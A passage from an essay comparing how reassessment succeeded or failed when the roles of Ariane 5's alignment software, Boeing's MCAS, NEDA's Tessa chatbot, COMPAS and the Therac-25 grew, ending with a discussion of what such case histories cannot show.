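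Part of the software aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after liftoff. On Ariane 4, it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that controllers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

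Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off, a number related to that speed exceeded 32,767, the largest value the program could store for it. The program treated the error as a hardware fault and shut the unit down. The backup ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

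The program's designers had identified seven numbers that might overflow and protected four of them. They believed the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, so they left them unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload. Their belief was correct for the horizontal-speed number on Ariane 4.

The project had rules for qualifying equipment, and the supplier rigorously tested the unit for heat, vibration and similar conditions. But the partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's flight path out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the software against it. The Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault. It noted that the supplier had followed its specification, and accepted that the engineers had technically valid reasons for leaving the real unit out of the full system simulations. But the Board still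 considered it risky to assume that use on Ariane 4 had validated the unit.

The original designers could hardly have known the exact path of a later rocket, but the project partners knew it by the time of the launch and needed only to compare it with the assumptions behind the old code. The Board wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, much as a car chip comes with a manual listing its assumptions. Stating the highest horizontal speed the software could handle might have saved the rocket.

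### A stronger function on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017, had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, examined the certification in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

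Boeing first designed the MAX's MCAS to act in tight turns at high speed. During flight tests, Boeing extended the function to low speeds, where the aircraft tended to pitch up when its nose was already high. The reviewers said this changed MCAS from a "relatively benign" system to a much more aggressive one. Boeing had analysed the safety of Revision C of the software requirements, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The reviewers found no documented safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

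Boeing considered high speed the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. It also believed that several mistaken activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would correct the aircraft after each, but the accident crews did not respond as it had assumed. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. The reviewers disagreed, because MCAS's function and implementation differed in important ways from the tanker's.

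Another Boeing analysis, which examined combinations of failures, already rated as catastrophic the worst failure of the sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air, so Boeing did not update it after adding MCAS. The American military matrix has the same weakness once software has reached index 1.

Unlike in the other cases, a rule explicitly required reassessment. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft must show that the changed parts, and any parts they affect, comply with the regulations. The reviewers found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process. It worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects, interactions between systems, or the pilots. Boeing also never updated its certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

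Information about the changes to MCAS did not reach the people who needed it. A report by the US transport department's inspector general, summarised by the aviation news service AIN (2020), found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the changes, which included a significant increase in the system's power to lower the nose. The FAA's flight-test staff knew of the increase, but key certification engineers and the officials who approved pilot training said they did not. The FAA had also first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, then delegated them to Boeing. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had 45 staff, while Boeing's own certification organisation had about 1,500.

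Boeing responded that it had cooperated with the investigation and made "robust improvements", according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). The Nation Thailand's *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds* reports that FAA managers pointed out that manufacturers often submit safety assessments late in certification. Two members of Congress said in a statement published by AJOT that the FAA had followed its process, using assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. A later audit by the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in it had led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The defence is therefore largely accurate, but this makes the case more worrying for anyone who hopes that a duty to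 reassess will be enough.

The people who analysed Revision C knew that flight tests often lead to changes in how an aircraft handles. They could have foreseen some change, but probably not the low-speed role. Boeing certainly knew of that role before the aircraft carried any passengers.

### Tessa gets new answers and loses its human colleagues

Tessa was a chatbot for the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. It delivered a programme called Body Positive. According to a news report collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 545*, the programme was meant to prevent eating disorders, not treat them. NPR (2023) reports that the version researchers tested could use only a limited number of prewritten responses. One researcher said they chose this design because "A.I. isn't ready for this population".

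Two organisations then enlarged the chatbot's role. In 2022, Cass, the company that ran it, installed an upgrade that used generative AI to write new answers. In 2023, NEDA announced that it would close its helpline, where staff and volunteers had answered calls for about 20 years. NEDA kept Tessa running, so the chatbot became one of the main places people could turn to.

Users soon reported dangerous advice. Tessa told people to eat 1,000 fewer calories a day and measure their body fat with calipers (AusDoc, *Chatbot for patients with eating disorders shut down after delivering harmful advice*). NEDA took the chatbot offline less than a week after announcing the plan to replace its helpline staff (Morris, 2023, *National Eating Disorder Association shuts down A.I. chatbot it planned to use*).

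The two organisations disagree about who knew of the upgrade. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, told NPR that the upgrade was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that nobody had told the charity about it and that the charity would not have approved it. Thompson also told NPR that the eating-disorder experts behind Tessa would never have scripted such advice. Another early explanation blamed "bad actors". That is hard to reconcile with Gizmodo's report that a psychologist who tried Tessa received the same kind of weight-loss advice as the user who first complained.

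No law or regulation appears to have required a new assessment after either change. NEDA's contract with Cass could have required one, but if Rauws is right about its contents, it permitted the upgrade in advance.

The researchers who built Tessa could not have predicted in 2018 that the charity would close its helpline five years later. They did foresee the danger of generated answers, and they designed the chatbot so that it could not produce them. But the company that ran the software removed this limit. The closure then made the remaining claims about Tessa's safety more critical, because fewer people would be available to correct bad advice. The closure resembles the hospital's decision to end the pharmacist's review, except that NEDA may not have known that the software behind its chatbot had changed.

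### COMPAS in the courtroom

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. As its name indicates, its original role was to help officials manage offenders. Its developer says he did not design it for sentencing, according to *36. Sentencing*, a page on a blog by Wisconsin's public defenders.

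Judges came to see the scores anyway, in the reports they receive before sentencing. One such report in Wisconsin concerned Eric Loomis, whom prosecutors had charged in connection with a drive-by shooting. According to Cane's case summary, *State v. Loomis*, the judge treated the COMPAS score as one factor in giving Loomis the maximum sentence on two charges. Loomis received six years in prison. COMPAS used 137 questions, and its maker would not disclose how the program turned the answers into a score, according to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* (Today's General Counsel, 2016).

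Loomis's lawyer argued that the use of COMPAS in sentencing violated the constitutional right to due process, while the state argued that the judge had exercised discretion properly. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), all seven justices of the Wisconsin Supreme Court sided with the state. COMPAS's maker, equivant, stresses in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the court allowed judges to consider the scores "if used properly". The court also found that the score had not determined the outcome, because other, independent factors supported the sentence.

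That finding places COMPAS in a role like the military standard's "influential" category. The finding is hard to check because even a judge may not know how much a score affected the decision. As a remedy, the court required warnings about the program's limitations alongside the scores, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). The evidence on automation bias gives little reason to expect a printed warning to stop people from relying on a score.

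This was probably the easiest of the five changes to predict. Judges often want to know whether a defendant will reoffend, and COMPAS estimates how likely that is. The court's opinion opens with a 2007 resolution by the country's chief justices entitled "In Support of Sentencing Practices that Promote Public Safety and Reduce Recidivism". After that resolution, anyone who supplied a reoffending score to the justice system could have expected judges to take an interest. Yet a scheme based only on declared purpose would have kept COMPAS in its old grade, because its maker had not designed it for the courtroom.

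### What would have caught each change?

| Case | First role and its assurance | What changed | Did a rule require a fresh look? | Could the first assessors have predicted it? | Who knew before the new role began? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | Added convenience to machines with their own safety hardware | AECL left out much of that hardware | Yes, but only a comparison with machines already on sale | Very unlikely in 1972 | AECL's designers |
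| Ariane 5 | Measured Ariane 4's movements, with a good flight record | The new rocket gained horizontal speed five times as fast | Yes, but the tests omitted the new flight path | Not in detail | The project partners |
| 737 MAX | Acted in high-speed turns, which Boeing had analysed | Boeing added low speeds and more power | Yes, and Boeing and the FAA followed it | Some change, but probably not this one | Boeing and some FAA staff |
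| Tessa | Gave prewritten answers, which researchers had tested | Cass added generated answers, and NEDA decided to close its helpline | Apparently not | The danger of generated answers, but not the closure | Cass knew of the upgrade and NEDA of the closure |
| COMPAS | Helped officials manage offenders | Judges considered the scores in sentencing | Apparently not, until Loomis appealed | Probably | The officials who put scores in reports, and the judges |

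COMPAS is the only case in which the original assessors had a good chance of predicting the whole change. In every case, though, a person or organisation knew about the new role before it began, and had usually chosen it. This favours grading again over fixing the grade in advance, at least for growth that begins with a decision.

A duty to grade again would have helped most with Ariane 5 and the Therac-25. In both, engineers moved old software into a new machine, an easy event to recognise. For Ariane 5, the new assessment could have been a single test with the right flight data. For the Therac-25, an assessor would have had to ask what each missing piece of hardware used to prevent and what prevented it now. Tessa's upgrade would also have triggered a new assessment if the contract had obliged Cass to announce it and NEDA to approve it.

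Such a duty can fail even when people follow it, as the 737 MAX shows. Boeing judged for itself that the low-speed extension needed no new safety assessment, and the FAA's key engineers did not know enough to object. A better rule would have required Boeing to report any increase in the function's power or operating range, however dangerous Boeing thought it was, and would have let someone outside the design team decide whether a new assessment was needed. The reviewers similarly recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to describe every functional change as early as possible, regardless of its preliminary hazard rating.

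In several of the cases, designed limits prevented harm, or would have, even if nobody noticed that the role had grown. The Therac-20's circuits prevented harm in this way. The Ariane 5 engineers could have switched off the alignment software at lift-off, when it stopped being useful. MCAS had no limit on its authority that matched the danger, and it did not compare its sensors. Tessa had a suitable limit, its prewritten answers, but this was part of the software that the supplier could change. A limit therefore needs protection from people who may want to enlarge the role, so the assistant's supplier should not be able to switch off the hospital's dose check in an update.

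Someone needed to monitor how people used COMPAS. The program produced the same scores whether a parole officer or a judge read them, so no test of the software could have revealed its new role. Officials could have asked courts which decisions they used the scores for. Someone also needed to read Tessa's conversations after the upgrade, because even NEDA's approval would not have shown what the chatbot would tell a person with an eating disorder.

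Monitoring how a system is used can also reveal that a safeguard has weakened. Therac-25 operators saw so many harmless error messages, about 40 on some days at one clinic, that they routinely pressed a key to continue. One operator did so after the machine had already given a patient a massive overdose. A manager who had counted these messages could have learned that operators no longer treated them as warnings.

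### What five failures cannot show

Case histories can disprove general claims. The 737 MAX shows that following a reassessment rule does not guarantee a proper reassessment, and the two Therac machines show that the same fault can be harmless when a guard is in place. But nobody can use these five cases to estimate how often roles grow, how often assessors foresee the growth, or how often it does harm.

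Four of the systems are well known because they failed badly, and COMPAS because a defendant went to court. When a system's role grows and nothing goes wrong, there is no inquiry. The Therac-20's fault only blew fuses, and people might never have understood why if patients had not died on another machine. Even serious failures often go unreported. Leveson and Turner cite American government auditors, who found that the FDA knew of less than 1% of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

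This selection can distort how valuable foresight appears. Suppose the roles of 1,000 systems grow, and assessors foresaw 900 of these changes. If 1% of the foreseen changes and 20% of the unforeseen ones end in an accident, 9 accidents will follow foreseen changes and 20 will follow unforeseen ones. Somebody who read only the accident reports would conclude that assessors usually fail to predict growth, even though they predicted it nine times out of ten.

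The records may also be biased in the opposite direction. Investigators rely heavily on documents, and a decision to remove an interlock or install an upgrade usually leaves some, but there are almost none when people gradually check less. The cases may therefore exaggerate how often growth begins with a decision that a rule could catch.

Hindsight makes changes look more predictable than they were. The Ariane programme's reviews had resolved thousands of problems, and the designers had found the type of error that later destroyed the rocket. A reader who knows which of the three unprotected numbers caused the failure can underestimate how hard it was to pick out beforehand. The sealed predictions in the proposed year-long hospital study would avoid this problem.

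The accounts have gaps. Leveson and Turner could not obtain details of AECL's software management and had to infer much of it from letters and lawsuits. The 737 MAX reviewers had about five months and did not have to agree on their recommendations. For Tessa, it is unclear from the public record whether NEDA knew about the upgrade, and Gizmodo reports that outsiders cannot tell how many of the chatbot's 2,500 users received harmful advice.
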